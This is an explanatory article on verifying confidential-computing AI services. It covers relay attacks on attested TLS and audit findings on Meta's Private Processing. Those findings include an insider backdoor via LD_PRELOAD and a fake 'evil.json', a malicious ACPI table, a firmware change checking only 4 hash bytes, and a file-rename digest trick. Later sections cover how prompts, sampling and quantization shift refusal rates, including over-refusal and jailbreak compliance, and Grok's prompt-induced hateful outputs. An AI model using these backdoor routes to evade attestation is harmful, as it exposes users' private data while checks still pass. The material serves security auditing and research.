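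Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has led the work on whether such designs are secure. In February 2025, Sardar told an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) mailing list about a flaw in a draft standard for attested TLS, in which a TLS connection also carries attestation evidence. The draft failed to authenticate the server even if the attestation worked perfectly. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) then looked for relay attacks in a model of TLS 1.3 with a server that attests during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for flaws in a protocol's logic while assuming that its encryption is unbreakable.

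In a TLS 1.3 handshake, the client picks a secret number x and sends g^x. The server picks y and sends g^y. Both can then compute the shared secret g^xy, but an eavesdropper cannot. From this secret they derive a key for the rest of the handshake, and later another key for the data. For any piece of evidence ev, Sardar and colleagues wanted the following to hold:

`client accepts ev with secret a AND server issues ev with secret b → a = b`

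In a relay attack, the attacker shares one secret with the client and a different one with the server, so a and b differ. The guarantee has three strengths, depending on whether the secret is g^xy, the handshake key or the data key. Each stronger guarantee implies the weaker ones.

They tested seven choices for what the server puts in the free field of its report. The right-hand column follows *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a later draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026).

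| | Contents of the free field | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce | |
| 3 | A value computed from the client's opening message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | An early version of the IETF draft |

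All seven allowed a relay attack, but some attacks are much harder than others. If the report contains only the client's nonce, the attacker just has to forward messages. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also has to obtain the private key. Sardar and colleagues consider that realistic, because an operator might supply the key from outside the TEE, a bug might leak it, or a faulty random number generator might make it predictable.

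They also concluded that attestation during the handshake cannot provide the strongest of the three guarantees. The data key depends on every handshake message up to the server's last one, including the message that carries the evidence, so the evidence would have to contain a value computed from itself. Attesting after the handshake avoids this circularity. Trail of Bits similarly recommends that developers have the evidence cover a value derived from the handshake's messages. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a system that ties evidence to the state of the current connection without changing the application or its certificates.

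### The affected products

CVE-2026-33697 is a publicly cataloged security flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on AMD and Intel hardware, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, that takes physical access or an advanced attack, such as inferring secrets from a chip's side effects.

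Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the problem in *TLS and TEEs* in February 2026. Version 0.9.0 tied the evidence to a value derived from the handshake, which achieves the second of the three strengths, according to Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each with a severity of 9.1. One was for accepting AMD evidence whose free field was empty or missing, and a verifier that does this defeats any protection that depends on the field's contents.

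Other makers also responded. Privasys published a series of advisories in September and moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) covers another Privasys library, which is vulnerable in versions before 0.5.0. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project was archived in July. Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, published an advisory on relay attacks the same month.

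The September draft by Sardar and colleagues still lists Contrast and Meta's Private Processing as vulnerable, and its timeline of responses has no entry for Meta. It is harder to say how exposed Private Processing is. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, March 2026) classed it under the first method, which relies on the client's nonce alone, so forwarding is enough for an attack. But in 2025 Bakos Lang and colleagues, who had the source code, had already described a report that contained the server's public key. With that key in the report, an attacker would also have to steal the matching private key. In 2025 the server could use one key for as long as it ran, but Meta's current design creates a new key for each connection, so the attacker would have to steal each one while it was in use.

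Another objection in the March slides is that a TLS nonce provides no freshness because it is not an attestation nonce. This seems too strong, because a random number the phone has just chosen rules out an old recording, whichever protocol uses the number.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) takes a milder view of attested TLS in general. It calls designs robust if their evidence includes session data such as the server's certificate, and weak if it includes only a nonce. It disagrees with Sardar and colleagues mostly about whether to assume that the private key stays secret. Sardar and colleagues also argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because published attacks on the chips themselves have lower severity scores. That comparison is shaky. AMD and Intel don't promise to withstand physical tampering, so two of the chip attacks on the list have no catalog entry,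 and an attacker may need just such an attack to steal the key.

The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested TLS. The draft that Sardar and colleagues criticized was withdrawn in July 2026. Its successor attests during the handshake and can attest again afterwards. Sardar and colleagues reply that the later attestation may stop relay attacks, but that the earlier one would then only add complexity. Sardar also helped write a competing proposal that attests only after the handshake, and the September draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed. The underlying paper passed peer review at the security conference ESORICS.

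### Which machine, and where

Tying evidence to the connection doesn't help if the attacker can get a chip's attestation key or forge its reports. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did this on Intel TDX in *DDRop*, using a small device attached to the memory. Such an attacker can produce a report containing any nonce and any connection key. If the verifier accepts every genuine chip, an attacker who has compromised one chip anywhere can attack users of all the others.

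According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks. (CVE-2026-100835)* (2026), Contrast accepted any valid report with the expected firmware and software, whichever machine it came from. To exploit this weakness, an attacker had to intercept the victim's network traffic and either forge reports or extract secrets from a TEE machine in their physical possession.

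Trail of Bits reported the same kind of gap in Private Processing as TOB-WAPI-10, another high-severity finding. The phone's checks did not tie the evidence to machines belonging to Meta. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta document each processor's chain of custody and verify that every enrolled processor is in one of its production servers. Meta has since published the identities of its authorized machines in external logs, according to Trail of Bits. A verifier that uses such a list adds a sixth condition:

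`AND chip(E) is in the list of approved chips`

This excludes a processor that an outsider bought and tampered with at home. But the list does not show where an approved processor is today, and users still have to take Meta's word that nobody has tampered with it.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, try to provide evidence of location. An operator could run the same software on the same model of processor in a data center or in a garage, and a standard report would look equally good. Their design brings in a second signer, the cloud company, and works roughly like this:

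1. The cloud company certifies a security chip in the server, or a virtual version of one, which records measurements as the machine starts.
2. The confidential virtual machine obtains a signed report from that chip and another from the processor.
3. The virtual machine links the two reports, and the verifier checks both signatures and compares the measurements that should appear in both.

The comparison is meant to stop an attacker from combining a processor report from one machine with a security chip report from another. Comparing only the first register would be too weak, because its value is not unique enough. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud and proved in a formal model that the location guarantee holds even if the host's software is malicious.

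The proof assumes that the cloud company protects its machines and certifies only its own security chips. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. Their argument makes most sense when an AI company rents machines from a cloud company that has little interest in its data. Meta's Private Processing is supposed to keep Meta out, but Meta has custody of the servers. The proof would also not yet work on Meta's hardware, because AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers that the proof uses to measure software after launch.

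*TEE Anchor* has the verifier check which organization a machine belongs to. If the organization is trustworthy and can prevent physical attacks, diverting a connection to another of its machines does little harm. The check helps a user who distrusts the organization much less.

### From the connection to the answer

When the evidence is fresh, covers the connection's key and comes from an approved machine, and the private key stays secret, the user knows which machine is at the other end. That machine may still depend on others. In Private Processing, the phone itself checks only the orchestrator. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe two models behind the orchestrator, one that writes the summary and one that checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards. A relay attack on the orchestrator's connection to either model could change the summary without affecting anything the phone checks.

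A secure connection also gives the user no evidence to show anyone else. To provide that evidence, the server can sign each answer together with a hash of the request, using a key that its attestation covers. A third party can then check that the attested program returned that answer to that request, even after the connection has closed. If the signed data includes a nonce or a timestamp, the third party can also tell an old answer from a new one.

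What the signature proves depends on what the program does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* considers a router in a TEE that passes requests to an outside model provider, and points out that if the router's code rewrites requests or replies, a signature proves only that this code ran. It does not prove that the provider received the user's exact words or that the user received the provider's exact reply. The proposed router therefore forwards requests and replies unchanged. But the provider's own servers are outside the TEE, so the user can verify that the reply is what the provider sent, but not which model produced it.

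## Code and configuration outside the measurement

Even if a user knows which machine is answering, its measurements may not cover everything that determines what it does. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the post that announced the service, phones connect only to code that meets Meta's transparency guarantee. But a phone can check only the code that the measurements cover, so it can't detect anything unmeasured that a server also loads.

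Suppose a server loads a measured part m and an unmeasured part u. A pass identifies m, but the host (the physical computer and the hypervisor on it) chooses u. In Private Processing the host belongs to Meta, and the design treats it as a possible attacker. To rely on a pass, the user therefore needs this to be true:

`for every u that the host can supply, m running with u behaves acceptably`

Careful code in m can make this true if u is only a port number, but not if u includes the kernel, because a malicious kernel can do anything.

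### From the firmware to the file system

AMD's Secure Processor measures what is in a virtual machine's memory just before the machine starts. Normally that is only the virtual firmware and the initial state of the virtual processors. The firmware loads a kernel from a disk that the host provides after this measurement is taken, so two servers with the same firmware would have the same launch measurement even if one had a backdoored kernel. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister et al., 2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, calls this measurement insufficient to ensure the integrity of the whole machine.

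Wilke and Scopelliti (2024), in *SNPGuard*, describe the usual remedy, measured direct boot:

1. The hypervisor hashes the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the kernel's command line.
2. It writes the three hashes into a reserved space in the firmware, then loads the firmware into memory.
3. The Secure Processor measures the firmware, which now contains the hashes.
4. Before starting the kernel, the firmware hashes the three components again and stops if any of them doesn't match.

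Although the hypervisor is the suspected attacker, it gains nothing by cheating when it computes the hashes. If it writes the hash of a backdoored kernel, the launch digest changes and the phone rejects the server. If it writes the hash of the approved kernel but supplies a different kernel, the firmware stops the boot.

Wilke and Scopelliti extend the measurement to the file system with the same kind of hash tree that Tinfoil uses for model weights. The kernel halts the machine if a block of the disk has changed. The disk is read-only, so they keep writable folders in memory, where SEV-SNP protects them.

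According to Eisoldt and colleagues, Intel TDX has one register for the initial firmware and settings and four more that software can extend later, typically with firmware settings, the operating system, boot settings and events after startup. SEV-SNP has no registers that software can extend later, so developers rely on stored hashes instead.

Customers of public clouds can't always use these methods. In 2024, Wilke and Scopelliti noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not let customers run their own firmware, and Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major providers kept control of critical parts of the trusted software. Meta avoids this problem because it runs its own servers. Its launch digest covers everything that measured direct boot adds, and Bakos Lang and colleagues describe hash-tree checks on the root file system. Although this coverage is good by ordinary standards,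 the Trail of Bits audit found two serious gaps in what the host supplied alongside the measured software.

### Environment variables that could load code

A Private Processing server needs some files that differ from machine to machine, such as certificates and network settings. In the version that Hess and colleagues audited, the host put these files on a virtual disk that nothing measured or validated. The virtual machine copied a predefined set of the files into its own file system as it started.

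One of the files contained environment variables, which are named settings that Linux passes to a program when it starts. Most are harmless, but `LD_PRELOAD` gives the location of extra code to load into the program. Anyone who could edit the file could therefore make the server run their own code with full administrator privileges. Hess and colleagues reported this as a high-severity finding, TOB-WAPI-13.

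The attacker also had to get the code onto the machine, which was possible because the virtual machine copied every file in the transparency-proof folder whose name ended in `.json`, without checking that it was a proof. In the auditors' scenario, a Meta engineer names a malicious program `evil.json`, puts it in that folder and sets `LD_PRELOAD` to its location. The virtual machine copies the program and loads it during startup. The program then replaces the main service with a backdoored copy that sends users' data out through the server's logs. The launch digest is unchanged and AMD's signature is valid, so phones still connect.

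Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. Because slashes aren't allowed, an attacker can't set an allowed variable to the path of a file in another folder. Meta also stopped copying files by wildcard.

NCC Group's auditors, Bakos Lang and colleagues, found the same file and rated the problem low. They noted that the file set network addresses and port numbers, and warned that changes to these would go undetected. Their finding does not mention that the file could also load code. Two professional teams with access to the source code thus judged the danger of this unmeasured file very differently.

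### Hardware tables that contain programs

When an operating system starts, it reads ACPI tables, which describe the computer's hardware and how to control it. These tables can contain small programs, which the kernel runs as it sets up each device. In a virtual machine, the tables come from the hypervisor.

Hess and colleagues showed that the host could add its own table (TOB-WAPI-17, also high severity). Their test table, 176 bytes when compiled, described a fake device whose startup routine wrote a recognizable value, DEADBEEF in hexadecimal, to a chosen address in the virtual machine's memory. They loaded the table with a standard option of QEMU, the hypervisor Meta uses, and then found the value at that address inside the virtual machine.

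SEV-SNP stops a hypervisor from writing directly to a virtual machine's memory, but in this attack the virtual machine's own kernel does the writing when it runs the program in the table. The tables are not part of the initial memory, so they don't affect the launch digest. Trail of Bits warns that an attacker could have used such a table to extract messages or encryption keys while the attestation still verified.

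AMD already knew about this kind of attack and recommended measuring the tables with a virtual security chip. Meta instead switched to a modified version of Stage 0, an open-source bootloader from Google's Project Oak. The launch measurement now includes a digest of the expected table, and the bootloader checks the host's table against it. The phone needs no new check, because a different expected digest would change the launch digest.

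### Measure it or treat it as hostile

Trail of Bits concludes from these findings that developers must either measure each piece of data that a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Meta measured the hardware tables and treated the environment variables as potentially hostile.

Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended making the complete configuration verifiable through attestation, but they accepted validation instead for the network settings because these describe Meta's internal infrastructure and can change quickly. If the launch digest covered them, Meta would have to log a new digest whenever an address changed.

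Validation is harder to get right than measurement because a validated file can have many acceptable values, while a measured file has one expected value in each release, which reviewers can study. Meta's rule permits 65 characters, so a 50-character variable has more than 10^90 possible values. Nobody can test them all, so reviewers have to establish from the code that none of them does harm.

Developers also have to find every input before they can apply the rule, and some inputs are not files. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the host could attach a virtual network card, which the virtual machine switched on automatically. An attacker could have used the card to send private data out. Hess and colleagues found that the host could also use the interface that delivered the hardware tables to place other data in the virtual machine's memory. Meta blocked the network cards and limited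 which of the virtual machine's input and output ports were open.

Even when the measured software checks an input, the check protects users only if the software acts on a failure. Meta's servers compared private files, such as models, with their transparency proofs before starting the main service, but Hess and colleagues found that the service started even if the comparison failed. The configuration made the check run first without requiring it to succeed, and users couldn't have detected the failure. Meta fixed this too, and in later tests a failed check stopped the service from starting.

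Some unmeasured input remains by design. According to the October 2026 version of Meta's white paper, the host passes files to the virtual machine through two channels, one that closes before the first user's request arrives and one that stays open for files that need refreshing, such as the revocation list. Software inside the virtual machine validates each file before copying it in, so the second premise still depends on that software being correct.

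### What a matching hash means to an outsider

Even if the measurements cover everything and every hash matches, how much outsiders learn depends on how much of the software they can inspect. They learn the most from a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same bytes.

| What outsiders have | What they can do if the hash matches | Example in Private Processing |
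|---|---|---|
| Only the hash | Confirm that the server loaded a file Meta logged | Models and system prompts |
| The compiled program | Run it and take it apart, though they may miss a well-hidden backdoor | Virtual machine images |
| The compiled program and published source code | Read what the program should do, without confirming that it came from that source | vLLM, the open-source program that runs the models, which Meta trims and compiles itself |
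| Source code with a reproducible build | Rebuild the program, get the same hash and study the source instead | Not yet possible for a whole image |

Private Processing's images were not reproducible, which Hess and colleagues rated another high-severity problem (TOB-WAPI-18). The log protects users from malicious code only if somebody eventually examines what Meta has logged and finds it. Changing one instruction in one program could be enough to create a backdoor, which would be very hard to find without source code.

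The auditors' example concerns the firmware, which someone at Meta compiled by hand and kept in internal storage. A developer with access to that storage replaces it with a version that compares only 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash during measured direct boot. The change goes out with a legitimate update, so Meta approves and logs the new launch digest. The developer then searches for a malicious initial RAM disk whose hash has the same 4 bytes as the real one:

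`average number of attempts = 2^(8 × 4) = 2^32 ≈ 4.3 billion`

At a hypothetical ten million attempts per second, this takes about seven minutes. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 10^77 attempts. The altered firmware behaves normally in ordinary tests, and its digest is in the log. If the source code were published and the build were reproducible, a reviewer who compiled the firmware would get a different digest and know that something was wrong.

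Reproducible builds would not have prevented the attacks that used environment variables or hardware tables, because those attacks did not change the image. Outsiders need both a measurement that covers everything and a way to find out what it covers.

Models and prompts are harder still for outsiders to check, because Meta shows them only to contracted reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. Hess and colleagues also found a weakness in how Meta hashed them (TOB-WAPI-19). For a package of two files, sorted by name, the digest was:

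`digest = H(H(contents of first file) || H(contents of second file))`

This formula omits the file names. A malicious engineer could add a file that nothing on the server reads, hoping reviewers would pay it little attention. On the live server, the engineer could then rename the files, keeping them in the same order, so that the server loads the extra file as the model and the digest still matches.

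The audit's summary says Meta resolved this issue, but the detailed fix review lists it as unresolved. Meta replied that these packages cannot make the server run unmeasured code and that its internal controls make the attack less feasible. The first point answers the concern that an attacker could take over the server, but it doesn't rule out the server loading the wrong model file.

### How much openness is enough

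Meta has partly fixed the problem with reproducibility. Its automatic build systems now record where each program came from, and every program in an image either comes from version-controlled source code or matches a version-controlled list of checksums. This makes it harder for one engineer to change something without the others noticing. It helps outsiders less, and Hess and colleagues say they still can't get full assurance by reading source code.

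Bakos Lang and colleagues think fully verifiable transparency would require every file and program to be open source and covered by attestation. They also encourage reproducible builds for everything. Until then, users have to trust Meta not to put malicious behavior in the closed parts. For private files, they suggest leaving copies with a third party, so that if concerns arose, someone could prove exactly what the servers had been running.

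The WhatsApp app, which checks the attestation, is also closed source. If it skipped the checks, the server's measurements would give the user no assurance. Meta considers the app's code publicly available because anyone can download and reverse-engineer it, but Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that verifying the app's behavior this way would take significant work.

Meeting NCC Group's standard would not guarantee that the software has no flaws. Both audit teams could read the file listing the environment variables, but only Trail of Bits reported that an attacker could use it to run code. Publishing the source would let many more people, including people Meta doesn't pay, look for such mistakes.

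Trail of Bits sees the problems its audit found as gaps in implementation and deployment, not fundamental flaws in TEEs. The two attacks on unmeasured inputs support this view, since AMD's chip measured what it was designed to measure and Meta could close both gaps without new hardware. But developers still have to decide what else to measure and how to validate the rest, and users can't tell from a passed attestation how well they did this. Trail of Bits expects other TEE systems to contain similar mistakes and thinks developers could catch many by testing with malicious inputs and misbehaving components.

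Meta's October 2026 white paper says eligible researchers will be able to run the logged programs in conditions close to those of the live service. It does not claim that they can rebuild the programs from source. Hui (2026), an engineer at Meta, lists a "Virtual Research Environment" among the topics of a conference talk on the system. In *WhatsApp Private Processing*, the rules for its bug bounty, Meta offers up to $300,000 for a way to run code inside the TEE, including by bypassing attestation. The limit falls to $50,000 if only an insider could carry out the attack. This lower limit would probably apply to both of the attacks on unmeasured inputs, because they require control of the host.

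Researchers may also have to wait to inspect the programs. If an image contains a security fix that Meta has agreed to keep confidential for a time, Meta typically releases the image within 90 days. The base images expire after a few weeks, so one could process users' messages and go out of service before any outside researcher has seen it.

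## Prompts, settings and tools that shape behavior

The most dangerous unmeasured inputs in Private Processing could run code, but inputs that run no code also shape what an AI system does. A sentence added to the system prompt can change how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and so can a number in a settings file. An AI system's output is a random draw whose probabilities depend on all of these:

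`output ~ P(output | weights, numeric precision, adapters, chat template,`
`system prompt, sampling settings, conversation history, retrieved text, tool results)`

The vertical bar means "given". Numeric precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each number in its calculations. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that alters a model without replacing it. The chat template is the pattern that joins instructions and messages into one text, with markers showing who wrote what. Sampling settings control how the system picks each word from the model's probabilities. Conversation history includes the user's latest message. Retrieved text is anything the software looks up and shows to the model, such as a web page. Tool results are what other programs, such as a calendar, return when the model calls them.

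An evaluator's results therefore apply only to the combination of these terms that the evaluator tested.

### Which terms an attestation covers

Providers measure different things. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a service that runs models in TEEs, lists the firmware, the kernel, the "inference workload", the container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver. It doesn't mention prompts or sampling settings, though the workload might include some of them. Meta's log, by contrast, has separate namespaces for the language model, the prompts, the thresholds and database used in its integrity checks, a list of trending topics, and a cache of the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on the GPU.

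| Term | Fixed at load or supplied later | Measurable in advance | Usually measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | At load | Yes | Yes in Private Processing and at Tinfoil |
| Numeric precision | At load | Yes | Partly: a hash of the weights file covers the stored weights, but not any rounding the server does later |
| Adapters | At load or chosen for each request | Yes | Only if the operator treats them as part of the model |
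| Chat template | Usually at load | Yes | If it is inside a measured package or program |
| System prompt | At load or with each request | Yes, if fixed at load | Yes in Private Processing; absent from Cohere's list |
| Sampling settings | Defaults at load, often changed for each request | Defaults only | If the defaults are in a measured file |
| Conversation history | With each request | No | No |
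| Retrieved text | During the request | Only fixed collections | Rarely; Private Processing logs its trending topics |
| Tool results | During the request | No | No |

A server can hash a web page or a tool result after it arrives and sign the hash along with the answer. The signed hash is a record of what the model saw, but it comes too late to affect whether a phone sends a message.

If the measured code works as Meta describes, Private Processing removes one hidden input, since text from one person's session cannot influence another person's answers. Its servers keep no conversation history, so the phone sends the whole history with every request, and the predictor discards its intermediate results afterwards.

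Some providers publish lists of what attestation leaves out. Prem, which also sells access to models in TEEs, lists three things in its documentation under "What attestation does not show": how its servers schedule requests and balance the load, what the customer will be billed, and what level of assurance each model in the catalog has. Cohere warns that the attested code "still has to be trustworthy" because it has access to the customer's data, and offers open source code and reproducible builds as the remedy. Neither company warns that the same code can behave differently with a different prompt. They probably left this out because they sell attestation as protection for customers' data, and a badly behaved model can still keep data private.

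### Grok's system prompt

In 2025, xAI twice explained publicly how instructions had changed the behavior of its chatbot, Grok. The first explanation concerned the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed its system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok then kept talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement, which called the change unauthorized and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses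 Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes.

The second incident began at about 11 p.m. on July 7, when xAI updated code that supplied Grok with instructions. The update brought back some old instructions, and over the next 16 hours Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's account. xAI's engineers looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions, and they identified three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Grok followed these lines over its other values and imitated hateful posts earlier in the same thread.

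At least two terms of the formula contributed to this. The old instructions changed the system prompt and made Grok much more sensitive to another term, the text users had already posted. xAI fixed the problem by removing the old code and reorganizing the system, and its account doesn't mention changing the weights. An attestation that covered only the weights would have passed throughout.

xAI was publishing its prompts by then, but this did not help. Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, a post on a widely read blog about language models, pointed out that the line about offending people was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the published copy by hand, and nothing tied that copy to the text on the servers.

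Prompts can also make a model safer, and xAI relies on this. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), putting the refusal policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces" how often Grok 4 answers harmful requests, and telling it to be honest makes it lie less. The card doesn't give the rates for the model without these instructions. But if Grok 4's safety depends partly on the prompt, a hash of the weights identifies only part of what xAI tested.

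### Anthropic's serving faults

In 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software at the same temperature. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote in the comment, which Willison quotes. He may well have been right at the time, but a year later Claude did get worse, even though Anthropic was trying to serve the same models.

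InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's report on what happened that August and September:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- Anthropic misconfigured servers that used Google's TPU chips, which corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on August 25–28 and from Sonnet 4 until September 2.
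- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It was in the step that picks out the most probable next tokens.

Anthropic served Claude on three kinds of hardware and intended users to get the same quality from each. But users saw odd characters and broken code, and the system selected worse answers more often than it should have, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on September 17.

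Attestation would have caught none of these faults unless someone already knew which configuration or compiled program was bad. A misrouted request could have reached a server with good measurements, and Prem's list of omissions includes load balancing. Measuring the compiled arithmetic routines, as Meta does, at least lets an operator see which servers have a faulty version once someone has found the fault.

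In a case closer to a controlled experiment, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, got worse for some users in spring 2026, while developers who used the same models through the company's programming interface noticed no change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the product around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks. A change on March 26 was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a conversation had been inactive for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in most final answers.

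Anthropic tested the new prompt line for several weeks and saw no loss of quality. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and on one of them the line reduced the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Outsiders who see only that a prompt's hash has changed will find such effects much harder to detect than the developer did.

### How much prompts change refusals

These incidents show that behavior can change while the weights stay the same, but they don't show how large the effect on safety usually is. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured this effect by giving 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. The prompts came in eight families, at three levels of detail, with instructions such as to answer directly, refuse unsafe requests or ask for clarification. For the analysis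 of refusals, ten open models each responded to 850 requests, some harmful and others safe but dangerous-looking.

A prompt can increase refusals by making the model better at recognizing unsafe requests, or by making it refuse more of everything. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two effects like this:

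`d′ = z(H) − z(FA)`
`c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]`

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes better between safe and unsafe requests, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. Prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.302 under prompts that emphasized refusing and 0.553 under those that emphasized answering. The difference had the same direction in all 13 models. More detailed prompts made models refuse more without reliably improving how well they distinguished safe from unsafe requests.

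Solving the two equations for H and FA turns these averages into rates. With d′ held at 2.4, near the values in the study:

| Prompt emphasizes | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 82% | 7% |
| Answering | 74% | 4% |

The model therefore lets through 26% of unsafe requests instead of 18%, about 40% more, although its weights are the same. The evidence is thinner for the most capable models, because cost limited GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 28–30 requests each.

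Individual prompts can have larger effects. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested attacks that try to persuade a model with arguments. With no system prompt, its base model complied with 59.3% of requests that used a logical appeal, and a system prompt reduced this to 46.2%. *OffTopicEval* (2025) studied requests that were outside a model's assigned job but not necessarily harmful. Llama 3.3 refused 18% of these requests with a one-paragraph system prompt, 75% with six paragraphs and 71% with eight, so adding instructions doesn't always help.

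### Sampling and precision

The main sampling setting is the temperature, T, which controls how much the system favors the most probable words. Suppose a model's reply can open in only two ways, one leading to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer, and the model gives them scores of 2 and 0. The chance of a refusal is:

`p(refuse) = e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(0/T))`

The model refuses 88% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.5, and the rate approaches 100% as T approaches zero. But if the harmful answer scores higher than the refusal, lowering the temperature makes the harmful answer more likely, so no temperature is safest for every request.

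Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts produced more than one category of answer (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable word, 5% to 12% of prompts did so. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences on the GPU and to inconsistent grading.

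Higher temperatures made the answers less consistent but not clearly more harmful. Full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased harmfulness in models based on Llama but made no clear difference in models based on Mistral. It also found that training a model further on new data made it less safe, while training it on its own output had a much smaller effect. Adapters are a common way to do further training, so an unmeasured adapter could undo the safety of measured weights.

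Precision can matter even more when a provider quantizes a model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality held up or improved, so they would have passed ordinary quality tests, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit quantization can make a model more or less safe. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, while the original complied with 45.0%. Kadadekar tested 4-bit copies of the same model made with two other common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, and found that their refusal rates for harmful requests were 23 and 21 percentage points lower than the original's.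 The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different requests and quantization methods, but users can't tell from a "4-bit" label whether a model has become safer.

Kaya traced the change to the particular rounding errors in each copy. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, and reversing the real errors reversed the estimated effect. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not change the behavior of either model in which Kaya had found an effect. In Kadadekar's tests, it changed no model's refusal rate by more than 3 points.

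A quantized file has a different hash from the original, so a check on the weights file can detect the substitution. It cannot detect rounding that happens later. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results about the earlier text in a key-value cache, and a server can save memory by rounding those instead of the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how often models refused 320 harmful requests with the weights unchanged and the cache stored at different precisions:

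| Model | 16-bit cache | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |

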